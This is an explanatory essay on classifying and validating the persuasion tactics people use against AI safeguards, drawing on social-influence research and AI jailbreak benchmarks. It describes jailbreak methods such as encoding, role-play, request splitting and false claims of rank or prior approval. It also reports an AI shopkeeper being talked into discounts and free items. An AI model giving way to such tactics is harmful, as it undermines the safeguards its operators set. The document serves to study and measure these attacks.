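# Building and validating taxonomies of the persuasion tactics people use against AI safeguards

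## Compliance-gaining, AI safeguards and the purpose of a taxonomy

Compliance-gaining is communication meant to get another party to do something they might not otherwise do. Researchers have studied it among people since the 1960s, in settings from door-to-door sales to parents persuading their children to do homework. People who want an AI system to do something its rules forbid now often use it too, by arguing, pleading, claiming authority or applying pressure. Several research groups have sorted these attempts into taxonomies, which are sets of categories with definitions and rules for assigning cases. Few of these groups have checked whether the categories work as measuring instruments.

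In a low-stakes example, a customer who has returned an item asks an AI service assistant to put the refund on a new gift card and email it to an address outside the customer's account. Shop policy allows this only with prior approval, which the customer doesn't have. When the assistant declines, the customer may say that the matter is urgent, that an earlier agent already agreed, or that the shop's records are out of date, and may then ask for a manager. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 17 situations of this sort, set at an imaginary retailer, with a second AI model playing the customer. The simulated customer never sees the shop's policy, so it has to find the weak points through ordinary conversation, and it changes its approach according to the replies. Each forbidden request also has at least one permitted counterpart, in this case a refund to a gift card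 already on the account.

Real customers behave in much the same way. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's model Claude ran a small shop in the office lunchroom, and employees pressed it for deals over many months. Anthropic reported that during the first phase, employees talked it into numerous discount codes and got some items free, including a bag of chips.

### Compliance, persuasion and obedience

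Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request, which may be open or implied, as long as the target recognises that they are being urged to respond in a certain way. Strictly, compliance is the outcome and compliance-gaining is the attempt, which can fail. Gass and Seiter, in *Compliance Gaining*, remark that "compliance seeking" would be a better name, though they keep the traditional one. A list of tactics used against AI safeguards that includes only successful attempts will leave out whatever people try without success, and a safety team needs to know about both.

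Compliance is measured by behaviour. A customer can get a refund without convincing anyone that the policy is unfair, and researchers need not settle whether an AI system has attitudes to change. Hashemi Rad and colleagues could therefore score their test without asking what the assistant "believed". The assistant fails if it uses a tool that the task forbids, or if the shop's database ends up in a different state from the one the authorised actions would have produced, ignoring differences in the wording of free-text fields.

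Researchers disagree about how much pressure compliance-gaining can involve. *The Science of Gaining Compliance* (Boster, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) treats it as interaction between people that aims to change behaviour and does not rely on pressure. But the best-known early list of tactics, published by the sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt in 1967, includes threats and continued punishment until the target gives in. The wider definition suits AI safeguards better because users do threaten and badger chatbots, and a taxonomy based on the narrower one would leave those tactics out.

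Obedience occurs, according to W. W. Norton's *What Is Social Influence?*, when a less powerful person submits to an authority figure's demand. Cialdini and Goldstein class influence based on an authority's expertise as compliance, and influence based on rank in a hierarchy as obedience. An AI service assistant deals with both, because it should follow the shop's policy as an order but may decline the customer's requests. A customer who claims to be a regional manager is trying to pass a request off as an order. The claim is still a compliance-gaining tactic, because typing it confers no rank. Many lists would label both this claim and a user's claim to be a doctor "authority", which hides the difference between claiming rank and claiming expertise.

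### How a system comes to refuse

Learning to produce text from very large amounts of existing text does not by itself make a language model refuse reliably, so developers add refusals afterwards. They train the model further to decline harmful requests, and once it is in use they may also filter its inputs and outputs, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes. The business that deploys the model can add its own written rules, like the refund policy. All of these are safeguards, which here means anything that makes an AI system decline or limit a request. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Molchanovskyi and colleagues, 2025) noted that three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards to their new models. Other parts of training can make a model more willing to comply. Anthropic suspected that many of its shopkeeper's troubles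 came from training to be helpful, which left the model making business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The company had added no special defences to the shop.

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to give what its safeguards are meant to withhold. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for its test, which covers single written prompts that aim to get past a safety policy. That definition would exclude the refund conversation, which runs over many turns and puts only a shop's money at stake. The broader definition includes it and is more useful for studying persuasion, because so much persuasion happens in the reply to a refusal.

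### Persuasion and technical manipulation

Many jailbreaks involve no persuasion. Someone may disguise the text of a request, for instance by encoding it, so that a safeguard fails to recognise what the request is for. Cialdini and Goldstein's definition of compliance gives a fairly clean way to separate persuasion from disguise. In compliance, the target can see that there is a request, and the tactic supplies a reason or a motive to grant it. The reason may be a lie. Disguised text supplies no reason and can work only if the request goes unnoticed. A false story about a family emergency might persuade a human clerk, for example, but a scrambled sentence would only confuse them.

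Most existing taxonomies either cut across this line or fall on the technical side of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for NIST, the US standards agency, arranges attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Maple and colleagues sort jailbreaks by the mechanism that gets past the safeguard, and their examples list role-play alongside encoding. That is reasonable for a security benchmark but less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether a model gives way to flattery, or whether seventy years of research on human influence is relevant.

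Some cases are hard to classify under this distinction. In role-play, the request is in plain view, but the fiction makes it unclear whether anyone is really asking. Splitting a request into small steps is also hard to classify. Psychologists have long studied sequences in which one request makes agreement to a later one more likely, and Dolinski (2016) devotes the longest chapter of *Techniques of Social Influence* to them. With a machine, however, splitting may work simply because it leaves too little evidence of intent in each step for a filter to detect. Hashemi Rad and colleagues dealt with this by separating delivery from tactics. They ran each situation in a polite and a commanding tone, and in fewer or more turns, while keeping the facts, the aim and the policy the same. A taxonomy of tactics needs a written rule for such cases, or each rater will decide separately how to code them.

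### Tactics and harms

A taxonomy of tactics describes how someone asks for something, while a taxonomy of harms describes what would follow if they got it. Claiming to be a police officer is the same tactic whether the user wants a stranger's address or a refund. Maple and colleagues call the harms "hazards" and keep them separate from tactics throughout. Their eleven hazards include violent crime, privacy violations and defamation. Any of the eight categories of attack can in principle go with any hazard, which gives 88 combinations.

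Mixing tactics with the content requested produces categories that are hard to interpret. Suppose a list had one entry for "appeals to sympathy" and another for "requests for medical information". A patient's tearful plea for a dosage would belong in both, and a model's poor score on either could reflect a susceptibility to tearful pleas or a gap in its medical safeguards. The drawback of separate lists is that anyone ranking incidents by danger needs both, because the tactic doesn't indicate how serious a case is.

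### What people use a taxonomy of tactics for

Boster (1977) argued in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection* that researchers need categories because a persuader in any situation could choose from "a virtual infinity of messages", which no science can study one by one. AI researchers face the same difficulty, and some have adopted the same solution. Yi Zeng and colleagues, for example, used a list of forty persuasion techniques to test language models in 2024. But researchers use such lists for different purposes, and each purpose requires different qualities in a list.

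The most familiar purpose of a taxonomy is to compare models. Maple and colleagues put the same harmful requests to each system twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak, and subtract the rate of safe responses under attack from the plain rate. They call the difference the Resilience Gap and found that, on average across the systems tested, jailbreaks weakened the safeguards. Breaking this score down by type of attack requires each type to mean the same thing every time. They assign every attack to exactly one category, according to its dominant mechanism. This use needs clear boundaries between categories most. If the benchmark also reports averages for strategies, meaning higher-level groups of related tactics, the tactics in each group must belong together, because an average over largely unrelated tactics describes none of them.

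Another purpose of a taxonomy is to check what a safety test has left out. Maple and colleagues are unusually explicit about this. Their benchmark implements attacks from all eight of their categories but not from all seventeen subcategories, and it leaves out multi-turn conversations. An attack based on "content framing and deception" is also missing from the reported figures because of a limitation in the automated evaluator. Judging by its name, that attack may have been among the closest to ordinary persuasion. The taxonomy shows these gaps, but it cannot reveal a tactic for which it has no category, and a test that samples every category of a poor list will look complete. This use therefore depends on coverage, the share of relevant real cases that fit some category, and one can only establish coverage with conversations from outside the list.

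A taxonomy for labelling real conversations has different requirements. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) used a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques to build a dataset of labelled, multi-turn Italian dialogues. Such labels are useful only if another careful rater would assign the same ones. The one-category rule, which works well for a benchmark, may also cause problems here. A benchmark designer can write a message around a single tactic, but people who want something seldom use only one, and Dolinski cites earlier work by Daniel Howard on how practitioners link several methods into a chain. The refund customer who mentions urgency, an earlier approval and an old record in one message has used three tactics. Allowing only one label for that message would lose two of them, and raters could disagree about which one to keep.

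The last use is detection. *Guarding the Guardrails* also reported that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, detected jailbreaks better when its instructions included the taxonomy. Other developers might train a dedicated detector on labelled examples. To be useful for detection, the categories have to predict something, such as whether the policy forbids a request or whether the assistant is likely to give way. A tactic may predict these less well than it seems to, because honest customers are often in a hurry, and sometimes an earlier agent really did approve the refund. A detector that treated urgency as a sign of bad intent would mostly inconvenience honest customers. Hashemi Rad and colleagues designed their scoring to address this risk, so an assistant earns credit for refusing a forbidden request only in proportion to its success with the permitted counterparts. Maple and colleagues raise a similar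 worry about systems that learn to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless.

### Five tests

These uses suggest five tests that a taxonomy of tactics should face.

- Its boundaries are clear if the definitions and rules settle which category a case belongs to, including the awkward cases.
- Its structure is sound if the tactics that it groups under one strategy have something in common that matters for the purpose at hand.
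- Raters agree if people working independently give the same stretch of text the same label more often than chance would produce.
- Coverage is good if most of the relevant things that real users say fit a defined category, with few left over for "other".
- It has predictive value if knowing the category improves a forecast of some outcome, such as whether the system complies.

A taxonomy that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. A single category called "tries to persuade" would have excellent agreement and coverage but give a safety team almost no useful information. Looking sensible is also weak evidence that a list will pass, since well-known lists of human tactics looked sensible too and still had problems. Boster pointed out that a father who tells his son that his friends would be proud of good marks in mathematics could be using either of two categories in Marwell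 and Schmitt's list. Dolinski found that psychologist Robert Cialdini's well-known six principles of influence were a poor fit for techniques that work through emotion, and added that researchers dispute where particular techniques belong. James Dillard's article *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection* (1988) compared questionnaire results with what people did. Researchers had been analysing the same kind of data as single tactics, as groups of tactics or as one overall scale, and only one of these three approaches matched people's behaviour.

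## How communication researchers obtained their categories

A list of tactics can come from theory, from messages that people produce, or from lists that other researchers have published. Each source makes some faults more likely than others. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, call a list deductive if researchers generate it from theory and inductive if they collect it from study participants. Their own taxonomy combines lists of both kinds.

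### Deriving tactics from theory

In *Compliance-Gaining Behavior*, Marwell and Schmitt (1967) wanted a "preliminary list" covering the wide range of ways people seek compliance. They mainly wanted to know why individuals use different tactics, and they applied their model to the relationship between social class and the schoolchildren whom adults label "behavior problems". The sixteen tactics that later researchers adopted appeared in a companion paper the same year.

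They started from earlier theory. Muir and colleagues identify their framework as the five bases of power, which the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven had proposed in a chapter of *Studies in Social Power* (Cartwright, 1959). French and Raven define power as potential influence, which a person can have without using it. Its basis is the relationship between the two people, and they picked out five bases that seemed especially common and important:

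- Reward power comes from the target's belief that the other person can provide rewards.
- Coercive power comes from the target's belief that the other person can arrange punishments.
- Legitimate power comes from the target's belief that the other person has a right to tell them what to do.
- Referent power comes from the target's identification with the other person.
- Expert power comes from the target's belief that the other person has special knowledge.

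These bases of power are not messages, since a foreman can get work done without ever mentioning his right to assign it. A researcher who wants to turn a base into a tactic has to work out what someone could say or do to exploit it, and one base may lead to several tactics or to none. French and Raven also had a different purpose, which was to predict how far a change in behaviour would outlast the influencer's presence. They expected the effects of coercion to depend on whether anyone was watching.

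Boster reproduces Marwell and Schmitt's definitions and calls their scheme the most detailed of its time. For comparison, Herbert Kelman's 1961 scheme had three categories, for messages that focus on the persuader's power, attractiveness or credibility. The table paraphrases all sixteen of Marwell and Schmitt's definitions.

| Tactic | Definition |
|---|---|
| Promise | The speaker will reward the target for complying |
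| Threat | The speaker will punish the target for refusing |
| Positive expertise | Complying will bring benefits through the nature of things |
| Negative expertise | Refusing will bring harm through the nature of things |
| Liking | The speaker is friendly and helpful, to put the target in a receptive mood |
| Pre-giving | The speaker rewards the target before making the request |
| Aversive stimulation | The speaker keeps punishing the target and will stop only if they comply |
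| Debt | The target owes compliance in return for past favours |
| Moral appeal | Refusing would be immoral |
| Positive self-feeling | The target will think better of themselves for complying |
| Negative self-feeling | The target will think worse of themselves for refusing |
| Positive altercasting | Someone with good qualities would comply |
| Negative altercasting | Only someone with bad qualities would refuse |
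| Altruism | The speaker badly needs help, and the target should comply for the speaker's sake |
| Positive esteem | People whom the target values will think better of them for complying |
| Negative esteem | People whom the target values will think worse of them for refusing |

Promise and threat correspond closely to reward and coercive power, and they can be just as hard to tell apart. French and Raven noticed that withholding a reward can amount to a punishment, and thought that whether it does depends on how the target sees the situation. A parent who makes pocket money conditional on homework is making a promise to a child who has never had pocket money, but a threat to a child who gets it every week. A rater who sees only the words can't always tell which it is.

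The other bases match the list less well. Expert power requires the target to believe that the influencer has special knowledge, whereas "positive expertise" requires only a claim that good consequences will follow, which anyone can make. Debt and moral appeal both draw on a sense of obligation, which French and Raven treated as part of legitimate power. However, debt and pre-giving would fit equally well in theories of social exchange, which explain behaviour by the favours people trade. None of the sixteen tactics consists of claiming an office or rank, although French and Raven had discussed office at length, with examples such as the judge who levies a fine. The shop customer who poses as a regional manager therefore has no obvious place in Marwell and Schmitt's list. Consistent with this, Muir and colleagues credit Marwell and Schmitt as a source for five of their seven strategies, but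 not for appeals to authority or appeals to logic.

Eight of the tactics form a grid. The consequences of a decision can come from the speaker, the nature of things, the target's own conscience or people the target values, and each source has one tactic for the good consequences of complying and one for the bad consequences of refusing. A grid helps someone building a list, because an empty cell shows where a tactic may be missing. But filling every cell creates categories whether or not people use them, and neighbouring cells can overlap. In Boster's example of the father and son, for instance, the friends' approval is a matter of esteem but would also follow naturally from good marks.

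Marwell and Schmitt did little to rule out such overlaps. According to Boster, they gave no detailed logical analysis of their categories. They later used factor analysis to group the tactics and tried to match the groups to French and Raven's bases, but found the match forced. The sixteen tactics seem to have been inspired by French and Raven's theory rather than derived from it.

Boster was more impressed by how widely the tactics could be applied. Marwell and Schmitt wrote a message for every tactic in four imaginary situations. By 1977, researchers in three further studies had done the same for eleven new situations, and they always found a suitable message for each tactic. This is good evidence that the definitions are general, but weak evidence that the categories cover all the tactics people use, because the researchers wrote the messages to fit the categories and so would not come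 across one that fitted none of them.

### Collecting tactics from people

Kipnis, Schmidt and Wilkinson (1980) took the opposite approach in their study of influence at work. They wanted to replace what they called "anecdotal evidence or armchair speculations" with reports of actual behaviour, as Mullaney (2011) recounts in *Leader Influence Behavior from the Target's Perspective*. They asked 165 graduate business students to describe times they had successfully influenced a boss, colleague or subordinate in their organisation. The researchers extracted 370 tactics from these descriptions and sorted them into 14 categories.

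Kipnis and his co-authors found the 14 categories "a bewildering combination" of ideas from existing research, so they wrote a 58-item questionnaire based on the descriptions and asked people how often they used each tactic. They then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. This produced eight categories: assertiveness, ingratiation, rationality, sanctions, exchange of benefits, upward appeal (getting support from higher levels of the organisation), blocking (trying to stop the target from doing something) and coalitions (enlisting other people's help). Upward appeal and coalitions have no clear counterpart among Marwell and Schmitt's 16 categories, most of which involve only a speaker and a target.

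The eight categories became the basis of the leading questionnaire on influence in organisations during the 1980s and drew a good deal of criticism. Dong (1992), in *Multidimensionality of Power Use in Organizations and its Correlates*, objected that the examples came from students, which makes it doubtful that the results generalise, and that the students worked in many organisations with different cultures. Kipnis and his co-authors also used separate samples for influence on bosses, colleagues and subordinates, so differences between these directions of influence may partly reflect differences between the people sampled. Participants all described their own behaviour, with no check on their accuracy.

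A better sample would meet most of these objections, but not the last one. People may forget how they got their way, or may prefer to remember making a good case when in fact they nagged. Mullaney reports that the researchers asked for successes, which would make this worse because tactics that usually fail would seldom appear in the answers. Dong mentions only attempts. Researchers who study AI systems have an advantage here because chat records preserve what users typed, including failed attempts.

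Two studies revised the list in 1990. Schriesheim and Hinkin used expert ratings and a new survey to examine the version of the questionnaire about influencing one's boss. According to Mullaney's summary, they concluded that some items represented their tactics poorly and that the tactics were not statistically distinct enough. They dropped sanctions and blocking, which left six tactics. Yukl and Falbe added four tactics from the literature on leadership and power: consultation (asking the target to help plan something), inspirational appeals to the target's values or emotions, personal appeals to friendship, and legitimating (establishing that a request is proper or that one has the authority to make it).

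Yukl and Falbe's additions suggest that collecting many examples does not remove the need for theory. The 370 reported tactics had not produced a separate category for claiming authority, even though the reports came from workplaces, where authority is part of daily life. Starting from theory did not prevent this omission either. Marwell and Schmitt left out the same tactic, although legitimate authority was one of five main ideas in the theory they started from.

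In *A multidimensional scaling of three sets of compliance-gaining strategies*, Cody, McLaughlin and Jordan (1980) had participants construct the tactics they said they would use in three situations and sort them into groups. In studies of this type, two tactics count as similar if many people put them in the same group. Multidimensional scaling then turns the similarities into distances on a map, and cluster analysis identifies groups of tactics that lie close together. The categories therefore reflect distinctions that ordinary speakers make, whereas in Kipnis's study the researchers did the initial sorting.

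The resulting typology had four categories: direct-rational tactics, manipulation, exchange and threat. A fifth, claims to expertise, emerged only in a situation that involved negotiating. Cody and his co-authors noted that some of their categories also supported those in two studies from 1979, which gives some reason to think that they were not an accident of one group of subjects. If the researchers had left out the negotiation, expertise would not have appeared in their typology, and the remaining data would not have revealed the gap. An inductive list of tactics against AI safeguards would have the same weakness if its examples all came from one kind of situation, such as refund disputes.

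### The dispute over inductive lists

A year later, in *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies*, Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin (1981) asserted that inductively derived taxonomies classify compliance-gaining more validly and reliably, meaning that they capture what people really do and give more consistent results. They also used multidimensional scaling to look for properties that distinguish the types of message their subjects had constructed.

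Part of the case for induction is strong. When researchers write the messages and participants only rate them, participants cannot report a tactic that the researchers overlooked. Cody and his co-authors made a related point when they urged future researchers to offer people more relevant choices. Scaling can show that people perceive differences between the categories, but that is limited evidence that inductive lists are better than deductive ones. To show that a deductive list would do worse, researchers would have to apply both lists to the same new messages, then compare how many messages each list leaves unclassified and how often independent raters agree.

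In reply to Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin, Boster, Stiff and Reynolds (1985) asked the narrower question of whether people respond differently to inductively and deductively derived lists. This may be the question that matters most for questionnaire research, because if someone who is willing to use threats on one list is equally willing on the other, a psychologist who wants to compare individuals can use either. Boster's earlier work suggests why responses might be similar. He argued in 1977 that people accept or reject a message according to how they expect the listener to feel about it, and both kinds of list will contain some pleasant messages and some unpleasant ones.

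Even identical responses would not show that the two lists are equally good for labelling conversations. People who tick prepared messages can respond only to what is on the list, but a safety team labelling chat records needs a category for whatever users say. Two lists could produce the same pattern of ticks and still miss different things that users say.

The lists also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Marwell and Schmitt's, Kipnis's and Cody's lists all include exchange and some form of threat or punishment, although the researchers used different methods and studied different settings. The lists differ mainly on rational argument, the use of third parties and manipulation. The agreement across methods is some reason to include the shared tactics in any new taxonomy. The other tactics need to be checked against real messages, whichever method produced them.

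### Combining theory and data

Researchers can also start from published work. Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole merged earlier lists into one with 64 entries, which Changing Minds' *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies* describes as an attempt at a full list. Muir and colleagues searched more systematically and aimed for a shorter list. They thought existing taxonomies were too tied to the settings they came from, such as charity appeals or close relationships, and wanted one that would apply to any conversation between two people.

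Muir and colleagues searched three databases, covering psychology, linguistics and computing, and found 2,129 records. They removed 1,950 after a first reading of titles and abstracts and another 104 after a closer reading, which left 75. They added 22 articles found through citations, read the full texts of those they could obtain, and excluded 63 of the 97, mostly because the articles were not relevant or dealt with mass persuasion. They took the tactics from the remaining 34 articles, classing 25 as data-driven and nine as theory-driven, including Marwell and Schmitt's.

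They extracted tactics, which they call techniques, from these articles and looked for those that appeared in several kinds of conversation, including negotiations, family discussions, medical consultations and the online grooming of children. They grouped these using a procedure "roughly equivalent to thematic analysis", a method of sorting material by shared meaning. This produced 42 tactics under seven strategies: rapport and liking, negotiating, appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, appeals to authority, social proof (pointing to what other people do or think) and pressure.

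This method lets researchers fill gaps in one source from another. Appeals to authority, for example, entered the taxonomy through studies of negotiation, argument and family life. But the review included only records that matched the term "persuasion", and none of the three inductive studies from 1980 and 1981 is among its 34 articles. Two of the three studies have "compliance-gaining" in their titles, which may be why they are missing. The method also favors tactics that occur in many settings over those found in only one. That suits a general taxonomy, but if people have invented ways of pressing an AI system that would make no sense with a human, the method would tend to leave them out. Muir and colleagues state that they made the taxonomy for conversations between humans.

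Merging lists can also hide differences in how they define the same term. For Marwell and Schmitt, altercasting meant saying that a good person would comply or that only a bad person would refuse. In Muir and colleagues' taxonomy, it means treating someone as if they were already behaving in the desired way. Raters trained on different definitions would label some messages differently.

#### The trial on transcripts

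Two members of the team tried the taxonomy on 12 transcripts containing 495 utterances. Five transcripts came from negotiations, five from attempts at persuasion between individuals, one from online grooming and one from a conversation without persuasion. The raters' intraclass correlation was .97, where the maximum is 1. This statistic is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things scored rather than differences between raters.

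The figure is impressive, but the raters labelled only the seven strategies and not the 42 tactics, so it doesn't show whether people can tell an emotional plea from an attempt to win sympathy. Both raters belonged to the team that wrote the categories and presumably shared an understanding of them that outsiders would lack. An intraclass correlation is designed for numerical scores, and Muir and colleagues do not say which numbers they compared. If these were totals for each strategy, two raters could agree closely on how often rapport occurs while disagreeing about which utterances show it. The single grooming transcript supplied 217 of the 495 utterances and was the only one in which the raters saw any pressure.

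Muir and colleagues took the trial as a sign that the taxonomy was broad, since they could label the speaker's utterances in all four kinds of conversation, including the one without persuasion. The taxonomy includes ordinary acts such as making a request, expressing an opinion and being friendly, which people often do without trying to overcome anyone's reluctance. This breadth would make it harder to detect attempts to get round a safeguard, because most harmless conversations would contain several of the tactics.

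#### What the public made of the tactics

Muir and colleagues next asked members of the public about the tactics. In a pilot with 25 people, some did not understand two of the tactics (conceding an argument and withdrawing a claim). The team kept both in the taxonomy but left them out of the main study. For that study, the team recruited 182 people in the UK and discarded the answers of 18 who had given every item the same score. The other 164 imagined someone trying to talk them into something they were reluctant to do, such as handing over money, working for free or stealing from their employer. They rated each of the 40 remaining tactics on a scale from persuasion (1) through manipulation (4) to coercion (7). They also rated how harmful each tactic was, how well it would work on them, how much choice it would leave them and how obvious the speaker's intentions would be.

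The average ratings ran from 1.92 for giving logical reasons to 6.60 for threats. Muir and colleagues had expected three groups of tactics, for persuasion, manipulation and coercion, but a cluster analysis of the ratings supported only two, one for persuasion and one for manipulation and coercion together. Raters put 18 tactics mainly in the persuasion group and 12 mainly in the other. They were too evenly divided on the remaining ten to place them in either group.

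| Strategy | Mainly persuasion | No clear group | Mainly manipulation or coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport and liking | Friendliness and help; compliments; pointing out similarities; personal disclosure | | |
| Negotiating | Asking for favours; giving reasons for a bargain; expressing an opinion; mentioning scarcity | Exchanging favours; making a request; promising rewards | Making the target feel indebted; reminding them of commitments |
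| Appeals to emotion | Humour; stories; empathy; promising that the target will feel a certain way | Emotional plea; making the target feel altruistic; altercasting | Guilt; anger |
| Appeals to logic | Logical reasons; information or evidence; counterarguments; arguing a case | Making a claim | |
| Appeals to authority | Citing one's own credentials or experience | | Referring to a superior |
| Social proof | | Citing group opinions; citing social norms | Peer pressure |
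| Pressure | Seeking sympathy | Playing down the request | Persistence; intimidation; forcefulness; threats; blaming the target; stating contractual terms |

Only rapport and liking falls entirely into one column. That isn't a flaw in the other six strategies, because Muir and colleagues grouped tactics by what the speaker does, not by how acceptable it is. But a strategy's name is a poor guide to how people perceive its tactics. For example, seeking sympathy and making threats both count as pressure, but seeking sympathy was rated 3.53 on average, about three points lower than threats.

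Raters scored two kinds of appeal to authority differently. Citing one's own credentials averaged 3.04, which placed it among the persuasive tactics, while referring to a superior averaged 4.76, which placed it among the manipulative and coercive ones. The raters thus drew much the same distinction between expertise and rank that a single "authority" label hides. Their ratings measure how people expect to feel about a tactic described to them. They do not show whether a rater could recognise the tactic in a transcript, or whether an AI system would respond differently to a user who claims a medical degree and one who claims to be acting on a superior's behalf.

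## Defining categories and the units they apply to

Anyone who merges lists of tactics has to decide which entries mean the same thing. Kellermann and Cole reduced more than 820 tactics from the academic literature to 64, according to Changing Minds, a website about persuasion. The subtitle of their 1994 article, "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion", criticizes that literature.

Names are a poor guide to which tactics match across lists. Marwell and Schmitt's "altruism" means pleading that one badly needs help, whereas Muir and colleagues list a tactic of making the target believe that they are being altruistic, which sounds closer to flattery. By its definition, Marwell and Schmitt's tactic belongs with "emotional plea" or "seek sympathy" on the newer list. Those two are also hard to tell apart. The public rated them almost equally on the scale from persuasion to coercion, yet one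 counts as an appeal to emotion and the other as pressure. A rater who hesitates between two similar tactics may therefore also be choosing between two very different strategies.

Longer lists of tactics have many more boundaries to define. Sixteen tactics make 120 possible pairs, 42 make 861 and 64 make 2,016. Most pairs are easy to tell apart, such as jokes and threats, but whoever writes the codebook (the written definitions, examples and rules that raters follow) has to find the pairs that raters could confuse.

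### When one message fits two definitions

Two reasonable definitions can overlap. In Boster's example, a father tells his son, "Your friends would be proud of you if you did well in math", which fits the definitions of both positive esteem and positive expertise.

Positive expertise covers any benefit that comes from "the nature of things", which could mean almost any consequence that the speaker does not arrange. As written, it includes both the admiration of friends, which is positive esteem, and the son's own satisfaction, which is positive self-feeling. Two raters who had read the definitions correctly could still disagree, so more training would not help.

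Boster called for further work to make the categories truly exclusive. In this case, it would be enough to add a rule that a message counts as positive expertise only when the benefit does not come from the speaker, the target's conscience or people the target values. The father's remark would then count as esteem. Another of Boster's examples, in which the father says that studying now will lead to success at college and an exciting job, would remain expertise. Classifying every overlapping message as expertise would also make the categories exclusive, but it would leave no messages in esteem.

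Some messages don't contain enough information to show which category they belong to. Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI assistant that granting a refund will lead to good reviews. This is a promise if the customer intends to write the reviews, expertise if the customer means that refunds tend to lead to good reviews, and esteem if the customer means that people will admire the assistant. A codebook needs a default for such cases, for example that a benefit counts as a promise only if the speaker offers to provide it.

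Two labels should mean that the speaker used two tactics, so raters shouldn't apply both just because they are unsure which one fits. The father gave his son one reason, and labelling it as both esteem and expertise would record the rater's uncertainty as if the father had used two tactics. If he had mentioned both the friends' pride and the exciting job, two labels would be right, because each would have its own words to support it.

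### Coding properties instead of tactics

A rater can also answer several small questions about a message instead of choosing a tactic from a list. In *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies*, Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin looked for properties that distinguish tactics. Later, in 1982, they and a third researcher, Georgacarakos, tested whether such properties could serve as a coding scheme. They collected people's open-ended answers about how they would persuade someone, derived a set of tactics from the answers, and identified the properties the tactics shared and those that set them apart. Three coders then classified the original answers by property so that the researchers could measure the coders' reliability.

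Eight of the tactics in Marwell and Schmitt's list form a grid, and two questions are enough to identify each of them. The first is what the source of the consequence is, and the second is whether the consequence is good or bad. The other eight need more questions. A threat and "aversive stimulation", for instance, both involve harm that the speaker controls, but they differ in whether the harm has already begun.

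Property coding narrows disagreements between raters. If one rater labeled the father's remark esteem and the other expertise, they would count as disagreeing. Raters who coded properties would agree that he described a good consequence of complying and differ only on its source. The researcher would then know which definition to fix.

Recording the properties of a message, rather than only naming its tactic, also works better for unfamiliar messages. For example, a customer might offer to praise an AI assistant to its developers, which isn't on any list of human tactics. Raters could still record that the speaker controls the benefit and makes it conditional on compliance. A safety team can also test whether a model gives in more readily to penalties than to rewards by comparing all the messages with each property, instead of guessing which tactics to group together.

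But answering four questions about each message takes time and sacrifices some reliability. If two raters agree 90% of the time on each question, and their disagreements are independent, they will give the same four answers only about 66% of the time. Someone also has to choose the questions, and a missing property is as easy to overlook as a missing tactic. The results can be hard to use, too. A shop manager would know what to look for from "Claims that someone has already approved the request", but not from a row of yes and no answers. A sensible compromise is to keep the tactic names for reporting and define each tactic by its properties, so that any two neighbouring tactics differ on at least one question that a rater can answer from the text.

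### Choosing the coding unit

Every label applies to a stretch of text called the coding unit, which may be a phrase, a message, a turn or a whole conversation. Many studies of compliance-gaining gave each message one label. In *Managing the Flow of Ideas*, O'Keefe and Lambert (1993) criticised this practice of labelling a whole stretch of talk by its function. They argued that it assumes each message carries out one coherent strategy, when researchers ought to find out whether it does or is a loose collection of thoughts.

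Their alternative was to cut messages into "thought units", roughly one independent clause each, and to group only units that say nearly the same thing. Lambert had used the method on 320 messages to an imaginary friend who keeps breaking dates and found 72 kinds of thought, which showed some tendency to occur together but did not cluster strongly. In another study, Lambert and Lee collected 85 messages that pharmacy students wrote for an imaginary patient and sorted the ideas into 11 themes. If each message followed one of a few standard strategies, some themes should regularly appear together, but only seven of the 55 correlations between themes were statistically significant, and all seven were below .30. Only three of the 11 themes played a significant part in how effective people thought the messages were.

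These findings are a good reason to doubt that one label can describe a whole message. They are weaker evidence that speakers have no overall strategy, since a person could carry out a single plan with different ideas on different days. The participants were also writing to imaginary people, who could not reply. The method does not by itself produce a general taxonomy, because each situation had its own list of ideas, and a team studying refund disputes would have to create a new one.

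Small units also miss tactics that span more than one message. In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone asks for a small favour, gets it and then asks for a larger one. In the door-in-the-face technique, they ask for something large, expect a refusal and then ask for less. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for $10 of store credit. If the assistant has just granted $2, the request may be foot-in-the-door. If it has just refused $50, the request may be door-in-the-face. If the customer has asked for nothing else, it is an ordinary request. The message is the same in all three cases, so a rater who sees only that message can't tell them apart.

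Muir and colleagues tried out their taxonomy by labelling individual utterances, but some tactics span several utterances. One is foot-in-the-door, which they mention as a well-known technique but leave out of their 42 tactics. Another is persistence, which they include. A taxonomy for chat records therefore needs labels at two levels. Raters can label each turn for the reasons it contains, then label the conversation for patterns across turns. They will still miss a customer who closes the chat after a refusal and tries again in a new one, unless the team links the two records.

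The definition of a sequence should also not depend on what the speaker planned. The customer with the $2 credit may have intended to ask for more from the start or thought of it afterwards. A rater can see that a larger request followed a smaller one that the assistant had granted, but cannot see whether the customer planned it. Definitions should also not depend on whether the speaker is lying. Muir and colleagues' description of pressure includes "behaving in a deceptive way", but a false claim of prior approval may use the same words as a true one. It is safer to define the tactic as claiming prior approval, and to record separately whether the claim was true.

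### Exclusion and priority rules

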